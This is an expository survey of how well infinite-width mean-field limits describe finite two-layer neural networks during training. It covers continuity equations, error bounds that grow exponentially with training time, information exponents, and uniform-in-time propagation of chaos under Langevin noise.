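# Infinite-width limits of two-layer neural networks: how well they describe training at finite width, and how many neurons are enough

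## Two-layer networks and their infinite-width limits

A two-layer neural network is the simplest neural network that can learn features from data. It feeds an input to a layer of simple units, called hidden neurons, and combines their outputs into one prediction. During training, each neuron changes according to an equation that depends on all the other neurons, so a system of thousands of neurons is far too complicated to solve by hand. With infinitely many neurons, the problem simplifies to a single equation for the whole population, much as physicists describe a gas by its density instead of tracking each molecule. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists infinite width among the simplifying limits on which such a theory can build, and compares it to the limit of infinitely many particles in thermodynamics.

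Real networks have finitely many neurons, so the infinite-width limit is useful only if a network of practical width stays close to it. Whether it does depends on the task, the length of training and the definition of "close".

### The network as a population of neurons

The network computes

f(x) = (1/m) Σ a_i σ(w_i·x), with i running from 1 to m.

The input x is a list of d numbers, where d is the input dimension. The width m is the number of hidden neurons. Neuron i has a weight vector w_i, also a list of d numbers, and one output weight a_i. The dot product w_i·x measures how strongly the input points along w_i. The activation function σ is fixed and nonlinear, for example the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). The factor 1/m makes the output an average of a_i σ(w_i·x) over the neurons.

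Training adjusts the a_i and w_i until f(x) matches the label y that belongs to each input. The squared loss,

L = ½ E[(y − f(x))²],

measures the mismatch, where E stands for the average over the data. Gradient descent lowers L by moving all the weights, one small step at a time, in the direction in which L falls fastest. Practitioners mostly use the stochastic version, SGD, which estimates that direction from one or a few examples per step. When the steps are small the noise averages out and the motion becomes nearly continuous in the training time t.

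Exchanging two neurons, along with their weights, only reorders the terms of the sum, so f(x) stays the same for every input, and so do the loss and its gradients. Because the numbering of the neurons doesn't matter, the state of the network can be described by a distribution ρ over the space of possible neurons, which has d + 1 dimensions, one for a and d for w. For a network of width m, ρ consists of m points, each with mass 1/m. If θ = (a, w) denotes a neuron and φ(x; θ) = a σ(w·x) its output, then f(x) is the average of φ(x; θ) over ρ.

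### The velocity of one neuron

Each neuron contributes only a fraction 1/m of the output, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights carries a factor 1/m too. Theorists multiply the step size by m to compensate. Otherwise wider networks would train ever more slowly. With that convention neuron i moves at the velocity

dθ_i/dt = E[(y − f(x)) ∇φ(x; θ_i)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ_i. The neuron's output rises on inputs where the prediction falls short and drops where the prediction overshoots. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, split the bracket into its two parts, which gives, up to notation,

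dθ_i/dt = ∇F(θ_i) − (1/m) Σ ∇K(θ_i, θ_j), with the sum over all neurons j.

Here F(θ) = E[y φ(x; θ)] is the correlation between a neuron's output and the labels, and K(θ, θ′) = E[φ(x; θ) φ(x; θ′)] is the overlap between the outputs of two neurons. The F term pulls each neuron towards positions where its output correlates well with the labels. The K term repels a neuron from positions where its output duplicates that of the others. Once f(x) equals y everywhere, the two terms cancel and the neurons stop moving.

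The other neurons enter this velocity only through an average, that is, only through ρ. So one can write down the velocity v(θ; ρ) that a neuron would have at any position θ, whether or not a neuron happens to be there:

v(θ; ρ) = ∇F(θ) − ∫ ∇K(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ′).

The distribution then obeys the continuity equation

∂ρ_t/∂t = −∇·(ρ_t v(θ; ρ_t)).

Neurons neither appear nor vanish during training, so the density in a small region can change only when neurons flow across its boundary. The divergence ∇· measures the net outflow.

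The continuity equation holds exactly at any width m. For a network with ten neurons, for example, ρ_t is a sum of ten point masses. A finite network starts from m random draws from some initial distribution ρ_0, and as m increases, the draws approximate ρ_0 more closely. The solution that starts from ρ_0 itself is the mean-field dynamics. Finite and infinite networks thus follow the same equation from slightly different initial conditions, at least when training uses exact gradients. In practice, the finite number n of training samples and the finite step size add two more differences, which some analyses include. For example, *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) compares the infinite-width, infinite-data flow with a network of m neurons that takes discrete steps on n samples.

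Four groups reached this limit independently in 2018. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) proved that SGD follows the continuity equation and gave explicit error bounds. In *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018) treated the neurons as interacting particles and derived both the limit and the typical size of the deviations from it, 1/√m, using formal arguments that they expected others to make rigorous. In *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, Chizat and Bach (2018) proved the limit for a wider class of problems and gave conditions under which the infinite network, if it converges, reaches a global minimum, but they gave no rate. In *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018) proved a law of large numbers for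 SGD without assuming bounded gradients, and showed that neurons which start independent become independent again in the limit, a property called propagation of chaos. They also trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at widths from 1,000 to 250,000, and the histograms of the output weights looked nearly identical from 10,000 neurons upwards. This is encouraging but coarse evidence, because two networks with matching histograms may still give different answers on the same image.

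### Convex in the distribution, not in the weights

A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a descent method cannot get stuck at a worse one. The squared loss is not convex in the weights. Renumbering the neurons gives different weights with the same loss, but averaging the original and renumbered weights can give a higher loss.

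Suppose a network has two ReLU neurons with output weights 1, and the target is ½|u·x| for some unit vector u. Setting w_1 = u and w_2 = −u reproduces the target exactly, since ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|. So does the swapped setting, w_1 = −u and w_2 = u. Halfway between these settings, both weight vectors are zero, so the network outputs zero and the loss is positive (1/8, if u·x has variance 1). The loss is therefore not convex in the weights.

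Seen as distributions, the two settings are the same point, half the mass at u and half at −u, and the hill is gone. The general argument is short. The output is linear in ρ: mix two distributions half and half, and the new output is the average of the two old outputs. The squared error of an average never exceeds the average of the squared errors. Hence the loss is convex in ρ. Written out, it is the quadratic expression

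L(ρ) = ½ E[y²] − ∫ F(θ) ρ(dθ) + ½ ∫∫ K(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ) ρ(dθ′),

whose last term curves upwards in every direction or is flat.

Convexity does not guarantee that training succeeds once the network is wide enough. Mei and colleagues explain why by comparing the neurons to a gas. Convexity applies to mixtures of distributions, and moving along a mixture means removing mass from one place and adding it in another. Gradient descent cannot do this because it moves neurons continuously. If the neurons split into two separate clusters, the share in each stays fixed for as long as the clusters remain apart. Training can therefore stop at a distribution that no small movement of neurons would improve, even though a transfer of mass would. This is why proofs of global convergence need extra conditions, usually on the initial distribution or on added noise.

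Representation is much less of an obstacle than training. Mei and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the lowest loss m neurons can achieve is only of order 1/m above the lowest loss achievable by any distribution over neuron parameters. A good narrow network therefore exists whenever a good infinite one does, but this result doesn't establish whether gradient descent will find it.

### Two scalings, two limits

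The factor in front of the sum decides which infinite-width limit appears. Suppose that training has to change the output by 1, that the network has 10,000 neurons, and that all of them shift their outputs in a helpful direction by the same amount. With the factor 1/m each neuron must change its own output by 1. With the factor 1/√m, which is 1/100, each needs to change by only 0.01, because 10,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 1. (The comparison assumes output weights of ordinary size in both cases. Weights of size √m would turn one scaling into the other.)

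With the mean-field scaling factor 1/m, neurons move a substantial distance during training no matter how many there are. The features they respond to change as well, which is called feature learning. Theorists call this kind of training "rich". Its infinite-width limit is the nonlinear continuity equation above.

With the factor 1/√m, each neuron's movement during training shrinks towards zero as the width m grows. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, give the change in a neuron's input signal as order 1/√m. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights, and training reduces to linear regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. This is called the kernel limit, and training in this limit is called lazy. The width needed to approach the limit depends strongly on the number of training samples.

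One formula covers both. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden show that at infinite width the output changes at the rate

∂f_t(x)/∂t = E[M_t(x, x′) (y′ − f_t(x′))],

with the average over data pairs (x′, y′). The kernel M_t(x, x′) states how much a correction at x′ alters the output at x, and it is the average of ∇φ(x; θ)·∇φ(x′; θ) over the current distribution ρ_t. In the mean-field limit ρ_t moves and the kernel moves with it. If the neurons stay where they began, the kernel keeps its initial value M_0, and the equation becomes linear. The survey *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) accordingly presents the two limits as complementary descriptions.

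The choice of scaling affects what a network can learn. Misiakiewicz and Montanari consider a target that is a single neuron with a smooth, increasing, bounded activation. A network with one neuron learns it from roughly d log d samples, but a very wide network in the kernel limit cannot learn it from any number of samples polynomial in d. This failure comes from the factor 1/√m rather than from the extra neurons. Under mean-field scaling, they expect very wide networks to learn the same target from a number of samples proportional to d. They support this with numerical solutions of the limiting equation but do not give a full proof.

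### The error at the start

Before training, a finite network differs from its mean-field limit only by sampling error. The infinite network outputs the exact average of φ(x; θ) over ρ_0, while the finite network outputs the average over m independent draws of θ from ρ_0. If the output of one neuron at a given input has standard deviation 1, the average of 100 neurons has standard deviation 0.1 and the average of 10,000 has 0.01, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many neurons.

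| Width m | Typical deviation of the output | Squared deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The squared deviation is the Monte Carlo error, which is of order 1/m. The calculation does not involve the input dimension d, so 10,000 neurons are equally close to the limit at initialization whether the inputs have ten dimensions or ten thousand, as long as the typical size of a single neuron's output does not change with d.

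The estimate of the small initial error assumes that the neurons are independent, but they become dependent during training because each neuron's velocity depends on all the others. A chance surplus of neurons in one region changes the repulsion everywhere. This pushes all neurons slightly off the paths they would follow in the infinite network, which changes the repulsion again. This feedback amplifies the error where nearby paths diverge, and the standard worst-case estimates allow it to grow exponentially with t. The error can shrink where nearby paths converge, typically close to a solution. The mean-field equation completely determines the infinite network's path, but a finite network deviates from it randomly. *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes the distribution of these deviations with a second equation whose coefficients come from the mean-field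 path.

### Four meanings of "close"

Results about finite width are hard to compare because they measure closeness differently. At least four notions are in use.

The loosest form of agreement is equal loss. Two networks can have the same loss and still disagree on every input. If one always predicts 0.1 too much and the other 0.1 too little, both have a mean squared error of 0.01, but the mean squared difference between them is 0.04. This matters mainly while the loss is still sizeable, because two networks that both fit the target almost perfectly must nearly agree with each other.

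The function error is the mean squared difference between the outputs of the finite and the infinite network on the same inputs. At the start of training, it is the Monte Carlo error averaged over inputs. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, consider this the most practically relevant notion of error, because the two networks have nearly equal losses when it is small. If the infinite network has learned the target at time t and the function error is small at that time, the finite network has learned it too.

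The coupling error compares each neuron of the finite network with a twin that starts at the same place and follows the mean-field dynamics, so the twin's velocity comes from the ideal distribution ρ_t rather than from the m actual neurons. The coupling error at time t is the average distance between the neurons and their twins, which is zero at the start. Glasgow and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the function error is at most a constant times the square of the coupling error, plus a log(m)/m term that accounts for the random draw of the neurons.

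A small function error does not always imply a small coupling error. Glasgow and colleagues show that it does if the function error is small enough throughout training and a small nudge to a neuron never has a large effect on its later path. But if the best solution spreads neurons evenly around a circle, neurons can slide along the circle while the population as a whole, and so the output, hardly changes. We can't expect the coupling error to stay bounded for all time in such problems, so a proof that controls only the coupling error can fail even though the two networks make the same predictions.

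Last, one can ask whether finite and infinite networks can learn the same targets, even if they take different paths or learn at different speeds. The answer can be yes even when the function error is large for much of the run. Glasgow and colleagues describe a case in which the weights may grow without limit. The infinite network learns early by amplifying a tiny fraction of neurons that happen to start well aligned with the target. A network of practical width has no such neurons and learns the same target later.

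### Targets with an adjustable delay

To study how these errors depend on the length of training, theorists need tasks whose duration they can set. They usually use a teacher-student setting, in which a fixed network (the teacher) produces the labels and a second network (the student) trains on them. The experimenter then knows a perfect solution and can measure how far the student's neurons are from the teacher's.

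With a single teacher neuron, the target is a single-index model, y = g(u·x), possibly with noise. The unit vector u is the hidden direction, and the link function g maps one number to one number. Apart from any noise, y depends on the d-dimensional input x only through u·x, and the student has to learn u.

How long the search takes depends on the shape of g. For inputs with a standard Gaussian distribution, the natural way to take g apart is into Hermite polynomials, which play the role here that sine waves play for periodic signals. They begin

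He_0 = 1, He_1 = z, He_2 = z² − 1, He_3 = z³ − 3z, He_4 = z⁴ − 6z² + 3,

and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. The information exponent k is the lowest degree above zero that occurs in the expansion of g. The name comes from Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. A link function with a linear part has k = 1. The polynomial He_4 has k = 4. The plain fourth power has only k = 2, because z⁴ = He_4 + 6 He_2 + 3 contains a quadratic part. Two quartic curves that look much alike on paper can differ greatly in difficulty.

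The reason lies in the pull on a single neuron. Fix the output weights at 1, keep each w on the unit sphere, as Glasgow and colleagues do, and let the activation function equal He_k, the same as the link function. Write α = w·u for the alignment of a neuron with the hidden direction. The correlation F between the neuron's output and the labels is then k! α^k. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) gives the matching description in terms of the loss, where k is the order of the first term that does not vanish in its expansion around zero alignment. The pull is the slope of F, so while the neurons are still scattered and their repulsion is weak, the alignment grows as

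dα/dt ≈ α^(k−1),

with constants left out. A random direction in d dimensions has an alignment of about 1/√d with u. For d = 10,000 that is 0.01, and solving the equation from there gives the following times.

| Information exponent k | Initial speed of α | Time until α is close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | about 5 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | about 100 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | about 5,000 |

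For k > 2, the waiting time grows like d^((k−2)/2), so for He_4 it grows in proportion to d. For k = 2, it grows only logarithmically in d.

The number of samples needed follows the same pattern. For SGD that uses each sample once, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives the requirement as about d^(k−1) samples for k above 2, up to logarithmic factors. For He_4 in 100 dimensions, that is on the order of a million samples. Ben Arous and colleagues found that, except in the simplest tasks, SGD uses almost all of these samples in the initial search for a non-trivial alignment, after which it descends rapidly.

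The information exponent reflects the training method as well as the target. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) explains that procedures which rely on the correlation between labels and neuron outputs are not optimal. A suitable transformation of the labels before training can expose a lower-degree component. The generative exponent is the lowest exponent that any such transformation achieves, and it is 2 for He_4. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) ties the d^(k−1) scaling specifically to single-pass gradient methods with the squared loss. The mean-field equation also describes this kind of training, so the information exponent k remains the relevant number for comparing finite with infinite width.

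The infinite-width limit also makes the single-index model easier to solve, because a continuous distribution of neurons can be symmetric under every rotation around the axis u, and if it starts out symmetric it stays so. Misiakiewicz and Montanari use this to reduce the continuity equation from d + 1 dimensions to three: the output weight, the component of w along u, and the length of the rest of w. A computer can solve the reduced equation whatever the value of d. A finite network cannot have this symmetry, and with a target like He_4 its random imbalances have a long time to affect training. Their effect also varies between neurons. At k = 4 the waiting time is proportional to 1/α², so a neuron with twice the typical initial alignment waits only a quarter as long before aligning rapidly, and early neurons are already close to the teacher while most have hardly moved.

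## Proven error bounds for short training

The first quantitative bounds on the gap between a finite network and its mean-field limit grow exponentially with the training time t. The standard proof compares each neuron with its mean-field counterpart.

### Splitting the error in two

Let f_m be the output of the finite network at time t and f the output of the infinite one. The m twins form a third network, with output f̄. Because (a + b)² never exceeds 2a² + 2b²,

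E[(f_m − f)²] ≤ 2 E[(f̄ − f)²] + 2 E[(f_m − f̄)²].

The left side is the function error. On the right, the term with f̄ − f is the sampling part, which compares the twins with the infinite population. The term with f_m − f̄ is the coupling part, which compares the neurons with their twins.

The sampling part of the error stays of order 1/m, the Monte Carlo rate, throughout training. The twins do not influence one another, so if they start independent, they stay independent, and at time t they are m independent draws from ρ_t. The variance of a neuron's output may change during training, but sampling errors from earlier times do not accumulate.

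They do pile up in the coupling part. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, write the argument out in full. They follow the largest distance δ(t) between any neuron and its twin, which is at least as large as the coupling error, since that is the average distance. Let θ_i be a neuron, θ̄_i its twin, ρ_m the distribution of the m neurons and ρ̄_m that of the m twins. The neuron and its twin drift apart at the velocity

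v(θ_i; ρ_m) − v(θ̄_i; ρ_t) = [v(θ̄_i; ρ̄_m) − v(θ̄_i; ρ_t)] + [v(θ_i; ρ_m) − v(θ̄_i; ρ̄_m)].

The bracket with ρ_t remains even when every neuron coincides with its twin. It compares the repulsion from m random draws with the repulsion from the whole distribution, so its typical size is 1/√m. The proof requires this bracket to be small for all m neurons throughout the run. Large deviations are so unlikely that extending the bound from one neuron at one time to all neurons and all times up to T increases the bound by a factor of only about √log(mT).

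The other bracket is zero at the start and grows with the displacement. Neuron i is now in a slightly different place from its twin, and so are the neurons that repel it. Suppose that shifting all the neurons by at most δ never changes a velocity by more than Lδ. The number L is then a Lipschitz constant of the velocity (from here on, L means this constant and no longer the loss). Together, the two brackets give

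dδ/dt ≤ Lδ + b/√m, with δ(0) = 0,

where b collects the constants and the logarithm.

### Grönwall's inequality

Grönwall's inequality turns this limit on the growth rate into a limit on δ itself. Multiply both sides by e^(−Lt) and move the δ term to the left. The left side is then the derivative of e^(−Lt) δ, and integrating from 0 to t gives

δ(t) ≤ (b / (L√m)) (e^(Lt) − 1).

Debt grows by the same formula. Someone who starts with no debt, borrows a small fixed amount every year and never repays it will eventually owe mostly interest. The sampling error corresponds to the yearly borrowing, and L corresponds to the interest rate.

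A neuron's output changes by at most a constant times its displacement, so the coupling part is at most a constant times δ². Squaring δ turns 1/√m into 1/m and doubles the exponent. With the factor 2 absorbed into L and the sampling part added, the result is

function error ≤ C exp(Lt) / m.

The constant C depends on the task. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* gives it as a polynomial in the input dimension d.

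### The bound in numbers

Take L = C = 1 and ask for a function error of 0.01. The bound then guarantees this accuracy at the following widths.

| Training time t | Width m that guarantees an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 270 |
| 5 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 2.2 million |
| 20 | 5 × 10^10 |

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so t = 5 may well be thousands of steps. Speeding up training by multiplying the loss by ten doesn't improve the bound. The neurons move ten times as fast and finish in a tenth of the time, but L is ten times as large, and the bound depends on L and t only through their product Lt, which stays the same.

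The required number of neurons grows faster with training time than with accuracy. At any given t, an error ten times smaller takes ten times as many neurons, but at the same error, ten times as many neurons extend the guarantee by only log(10), or about 2.3 units of time.

For single-index targets with an adjustable delay, the bound quickly becomes impractical as the delay grows. In 10,000 dimensions, it requires 15,000 neurons at information exponent k = 2 (a delay of about 5 time units), which is a realistic width. At k = 3 (about 100 units) it requires about 3 × 10^45 neurons, and at k = 4 (about 5,000 units) a number with more than 2,000 digits.

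For k = 2, the required width grows as a power of the dimension d rather than exponentially, because the waiting time is only about ½ log d and exp(Lt) is then d^(L/2). With L = 1 the required width is 100√d, or 10,000 neurons in 10,000 dimensions and 100,000 neurons in a million dimensions. With L = 6 it is 100d³, which is already 10^14 neurons for d = 10,000. A theorem showing that polynomially many neurons are enough may therefore still be useless for choosing an actual width.

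Glasgow and colleagues call the Grönwall estimate pessimistic and consider it quantitative only for training times of order 1 or log d. The estimate is enough for some families of targets, which can be learned within those times.

### Why the true error can be much smaller

The exponential is an upper bound, and the actual error can be much smaller. For example, if the neurons do not interact and each moves towards the origin with velocity −θ, the Lipschitz constant L is 1. Two neurons that start 0.001 apart are only about 0.00000005 apart at t = 10, but Grönwall's inequality gives a bound of 22. If each neuron instead moves away from the origin with velocity +θ, L is still 1, and the distance does reach 22. The bound is the same in both cases because L measures how strongly the velocity varies with position, regardless of whether that variation moves nearby neurons apart or together.

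The bound is also loose because a single value of L must cover every position a neuron could take. For k = 4, a neuron's alignment α with the hidden direction at first grows at a rate of about α³, so the gap between two neurons with nearly equal alignments grows at a relative rate of about 3α². This rate is 0.0003 at α = 0.01 and 3 at α = 1. The proof has to use 3 for the entire run, although a typical neuron spends about 99% of its 5,000 time units below α = 0.1, where the rate is at most 0.03.

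The bound becomes uninformative at long times. If the neurons lie on the unit sphere, for example, no two of them can be more than 2 apart. With b = L = 1 and 10,000 neurons, the bound on δ passes 2 at t ≈ 5.3. After that, we can't tell from the proof whether this network is still close to its infinite-width limit.

Without further assumptions, the bound's exponential dependence on training time probably can't be improved much. Mei and colleagues remarked in 2018 that they do not expect an improvement in their general setting, because it includes unstable dynamics. The later proofs that cover longer training rely on additional information about the mean-field path.

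### The 2018 theorem

The argument so far concerns exact gradients and continuous time. The 2018 theorem of Mei and colleagues covers SGD itself, under these assumptions:

- The labels and the output φ(x; θ) of a single neuron are bounded, and the gradient of φ is sub-Gaussian, which means that very large values are as rare as under a normal distribution.
- The gradients of F (the correlation of a neuron with the labels) and of K (the overlap between two neurons) are bounded and Lipschitz.
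- The step size is a small number η times a smooth, bounded schedule.
- SGD never sees the same example twice.

Let D be the number of parameters per neuron, which is d + 1 for a neuron with one output weight and d input weights. With probability at least 1 − e^(−z²), the losses of the finite and the infinite network differ, at every step up to time T, by at most

C e^(CT) · √max(1/m, η) · (√(D + log(m/η)) + z).

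The number z sets the confidence level, and z = 2 gives 98%. Without the logarithm and the time factor, the bound on the gap is the larger of √(D/m) and √(Dη). It is therefore small only when m is much larger than D and η is much smaller than 1/D. For D = 1,000, a bound of 0.1 requires 100,000 neurons and a step size of 0.00001, even before multiplying by the exponential time factor.

The rate 1/√m looks worse than the 1/m of the function error, but the two agree. Expanding the square shows that the loss of the finite network exceeds the loss of the infinite one by

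E[(y − f)(f − f_m)] + ½ E[(f − f_m)²].

Until the infinite network f fits the labels, the first term can be as large as the typical deviation of the output, which is of order 1/√m. After that, the term is zero and only half the function error remains.

### Removing the dimension

The condition that m be much larger than D looks unnecessary, because the Monte Carlo error at the start does not depend on the dimension. In 2019 Mei and colleagues showed that the condition was an artifact of the proof. They put three systems between the infinite network and SGD and bounded each step separately. For fixed output weights, the steps contribute the following amounts to the gap in the loss, ignoring logarithms and constant factors.

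| Step | Source of error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite network to twins | Sampling of m neurons | 1/√m |
| Twins to finite network with exact gradients | Interaction of displaced neurons | e^(CT)/√m |
| Continuous time to discrete steps | Step size | e^(CT) η |
| Exact gradients to one example per step | Randomness of the examples | e^(CT) √(TηD) |

The dimension appears only in the last row. The sampling error in a neuron's velocity is an average of m independent vectors of bounded length, so its length shrinks like 1/√m regardless of their dimension. The gradient from a single example, however, has a random part in each of its D coordinates, which gives the random part a length of about √D. Over T/η steps of size η, these random parts add up like a random walk, to η · √D · √(T/η) = √(TηD).

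For a fixed training time, the required width therefore does not depend on the dimension, but the step size must still be much smaller than 1/D. In one of the paper's examples, where the network must distinguish two Gaussian distributions with the same mean, the sufficient width drops from order d to a constant, while the number of training examples stays of order d.

Each step uses a fresh example, so the run uses T/η examples. A wider network needs hardly any more, because the condition on the step size depends only logarithmically on m. But the exponential factor affects the number of examples just as it affects the width. For D = 1,000, T = 5, C = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the bound in the last row of the table requires about 55 billion examples. The theorem also applies when SGD draws at random from n fixed training points, in which case it compares training losses.

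The theorem is stated for the loss, the loosest measure of closeness, but its proof shows that with high probability every neuron is within e^(CT)/√m of its twin, up to constants and logarithms. This also bounds the coupling error and the function error.

### Trained output weights and added noise

The 2018 theorem requires bounded neuron outputs, so it excludes the ordinary network with neurons a σ(w·x) and trained output weights, because nothing bounds a. The 2019 theorem covers this case. Its abstract describes the case as "unbounded activation functions", which is a little misleading because σ must still be bounded and only the product a σ may grow. ReLU is unbounded, so it does not satisfy the assumptions of either theorem.

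With this extension, the bound is useful only for a much shorter training time. Under exact gradients the loss never rises, so the force on an output weight a never exceeds some constant, and a grows at most linearly in t. The repulsion between two neurons contains the product of their output weights, so the Lipschitz constant of the velocity can grow like (1 + t)². Integrating this over the run replaces T in the exponent with T³, and the gap in the loss is at most of order e^(CT³)/√m. The following widths guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 when C = 1, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

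| Training time T | Fixed output weights | Trained output weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,500 | 890 million |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3 × 10^25 |

Most of this bound's size also comes from allowing for the worst case. If the output weights stay at an ordinary size throughout training, the same argument again gives e^(CT).

Both theorems also cover noisy SGD, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step and adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to them. The noise can help neurons leave poor local minima, and at infinite width it adds a diffusion term to the continuity equation. For bounded neurons, the 2018 theorem gives the same bound with noise as without it. In the 2019 theorem, the required width for noisy SGD with fixed output weights does not depend on the dimension, but the bound still contains the factor e^(CT).

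When the output weights are trained, accumulated noise can push a single weight very far, and there is no fixed limit on its size. For this case, Mei and colleagues obtain a bound that is doubly exponential in T and again requires m to be much larger than D. They present it as the first quantitative bound for noisy SGD with trained output weights. It is informative only if T grows more slowly than log log m, which is 2.6 for a million neurons and 3.0 for a billion, so it guarantees almost nothing at practical widths.

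### Step sizes that depend on the width

In these theorems, the step size and the width can vary independently. In *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks* (2020), De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues instead tie the step size η to the width m by setting η = γ m^(β−1), with a constant γ and an exponent β between 0 and 1. The step size shrinks like 1/m when β = 0 and stays constant when β = 1.

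They analyse a continuous-time model of SGD, in which each neuron follows its exact-gradient velocity plus Gaussian noise that imitates the randomness of the examples. The output weights are fixed and the neurons smooth and bounded. For β below 1 and a batch of M examples per step, the expected squared distance between a neuron and its twin, taken at its largest up to time T, is at most

C_T (m^(−(1−β))/M + 1/m).

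The theorem adds the effect of the step size on the rate, but nothing about long training, because it does not specify how C_T grows with T. For 10,000 neurons and one example per step, the bracket is 0.0002 at β = 0 and about 0.01 at β = ½. A batch of 100 examples at β = ½ brings it back to 0.0002. Shrinking the steps during training also helps. If they decay like the inverse square root of the step number, the rate at β = ½ is again 1/m.

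At β = 1 the noise remains even at infinite width, so the deterministic mean-field dynamics are no longer the right comparison. The neurons instead approach a random limit. Each neuron's twin in this limit receives the same noise as the neuron, and the squared distance between the two is again of order 1/m. De Bortoli and colleagues illustrated this on MNIST with a million neurons that all started from the same weights, plotting one weight from each of seven independent runs. The seven values agreed at β = 0.75 but differed at β = 1.

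The model gives each neuron independent noise, whereas a real SGD step uses the same examples for all the neurons, so their random errors are correlated. This difference matters at β = 1. De Bortoli and colleagues leave a rigorous proof connecting their model to discrete SGD for later work.

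## Proven error bounds for long training

Training can be slow at the start or at the end. At the start, neurons can stay for a long time near a saddle, where the forces on them almost vanish although the loss is still high. This happens in the search for the hidden direction at information exponent k = 4. At the end, the loss can approach zero slowly. If it falls like 1/t², reaching a loss of 0.0001 takes about 100 units of time. For a function error of 0.0001 at that time, the exponential bound with L = C = 1 requires about 3 × 10^47 neurons.

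A better bound needs a reason why neighbouring neurons don't separate at the highest possible rate for the whole run.

### Noise that erases small displacements

Random noise can supply such a reason, because after enough random kicks a neuron's position hardly depends on where it started. The noise of ordinary SGD averages out when the steps are small, so theorists add Gaussian noise and a slight shrinking of the weights, as in noisy SGD. In continuous time, this gives the mean-field Langevin dynamics:

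dθ_i = v(θ_i; ρ_m) dt − λθ_i dt + √(2τ) dW_i.

Here dW_i is a small Gaussian step, independent for each neuron, and τ is the noise level, which physicists call the temperature. The weight decay λ keeps the noise from making the neurons' parameters grow without bound.

The infinite network under this rule no longer minimizes the loss alone. Writing ℓ for the loss, it minimizes the free energy

G(ρ) = ℓ(ρ) + (λ/2) ∫ |θ|² ρ(dθ) + τ ∫ ρ log ρ,

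whose last term is smaller the more the neurons spread out. Since the loss is convex in ρ, the free energy has a single minimum ρ_∞, and the noisy dynamics have no other resting point.

The speed of the approach to ρ_∞ depends on a logarithmic Sobolev inequality. Take any distribution ρ and freeze the forces that this population exerts. A single neuron that moves under the frozen forces and the noise would eventually settle into some distribution ρ̂. The inequality, with a constant κ > 0, is

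H(ρ | ρ̂) ≤ I(ρ | ρ̂) / (2κ).

The relative entropy H measures how far ρ is from ρ̂. The Fisher information I is the average of |∇ log(ρ/ρ̂)|² over ρ, and it measures how strongly the forces and the noise still drive ρ towards ρ̂. Since I is at least 2κH, a population far from equilibrium must still be moving. The free energy falls at the rate τ²I, and convexity limits its excess over the minimum to τH. The excess therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2κτt).

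Chen, Ren and Wang (2022), in *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics*, extended this to finite networks. They assume that the loss is convex in ρ, that the forces are Lipschitz and that the logarithmic Sobolev inequality holds with the same κ for every ρ. The m neurons then approach m independent draws from ρ_∞ at an exponential rate that does not depend on m, until the mean squared distance per neuron (under the best pairing) is of order 1/m. If the neurons start out independent, their distance from the mean-field distribution at the same time tends to zero as m grows, uniformly over all training times.

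A rough calculation shows how convergence to an equilibrium ρ_∞ keeps the error bound from growing exponentially with training time. Early in training, the squared error is at most about e^(Lt)/m. Late in training, both networks are close to ρ_∞, so the error is at most about e^(−rt) + 1/m for some rate r. Since the first bound rises with time and the second falls, the combined bound is largest where they cross, at t ≈ log(m)/(L + r), and its value there is about m^(−r/(L+r)). For r = L and a million neurons, the squared error is at most about 0.001 at all times.

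Most earlier results of this type, for general systems of interacting particles, assumed either weak interactions or a convex interaction potential. Neurons interact strongly, and their interaction potential is not convex. Chen, Ren and Wang point out that when forces depend only on the difference between two particles' positions, convexity in ρ and convexity of the potential are incompatible, except in trivial cases. Their proof uses convexity in ρ, which the squared loss always has, and does not need a convex potential.

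Suzuki, Nitanda and Wu proved in 2022 that the error stays of order 1/m at all times, but they assumed a penalty on large weights that grows faster than quadratically, and their constants depend on the dimension. Chen, Ren and Wang's proof works with ordinary weight decay. A companion paper, *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for kinetic mean field Langevin dynamics* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), extended the result to training with momentum.

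### The price of low noise

The constant κ can be tiny. If a neuron has to cross a hill of height h to get from one valley to another, κ is typically around e^(−h/τ), because only a rare series of kicks carries the neuron over. In bounds from before 2024, a small κ increased the required width as well as the training time, because the bound on the gap between the finite and the infinite network's objective was of order τ/(κm).

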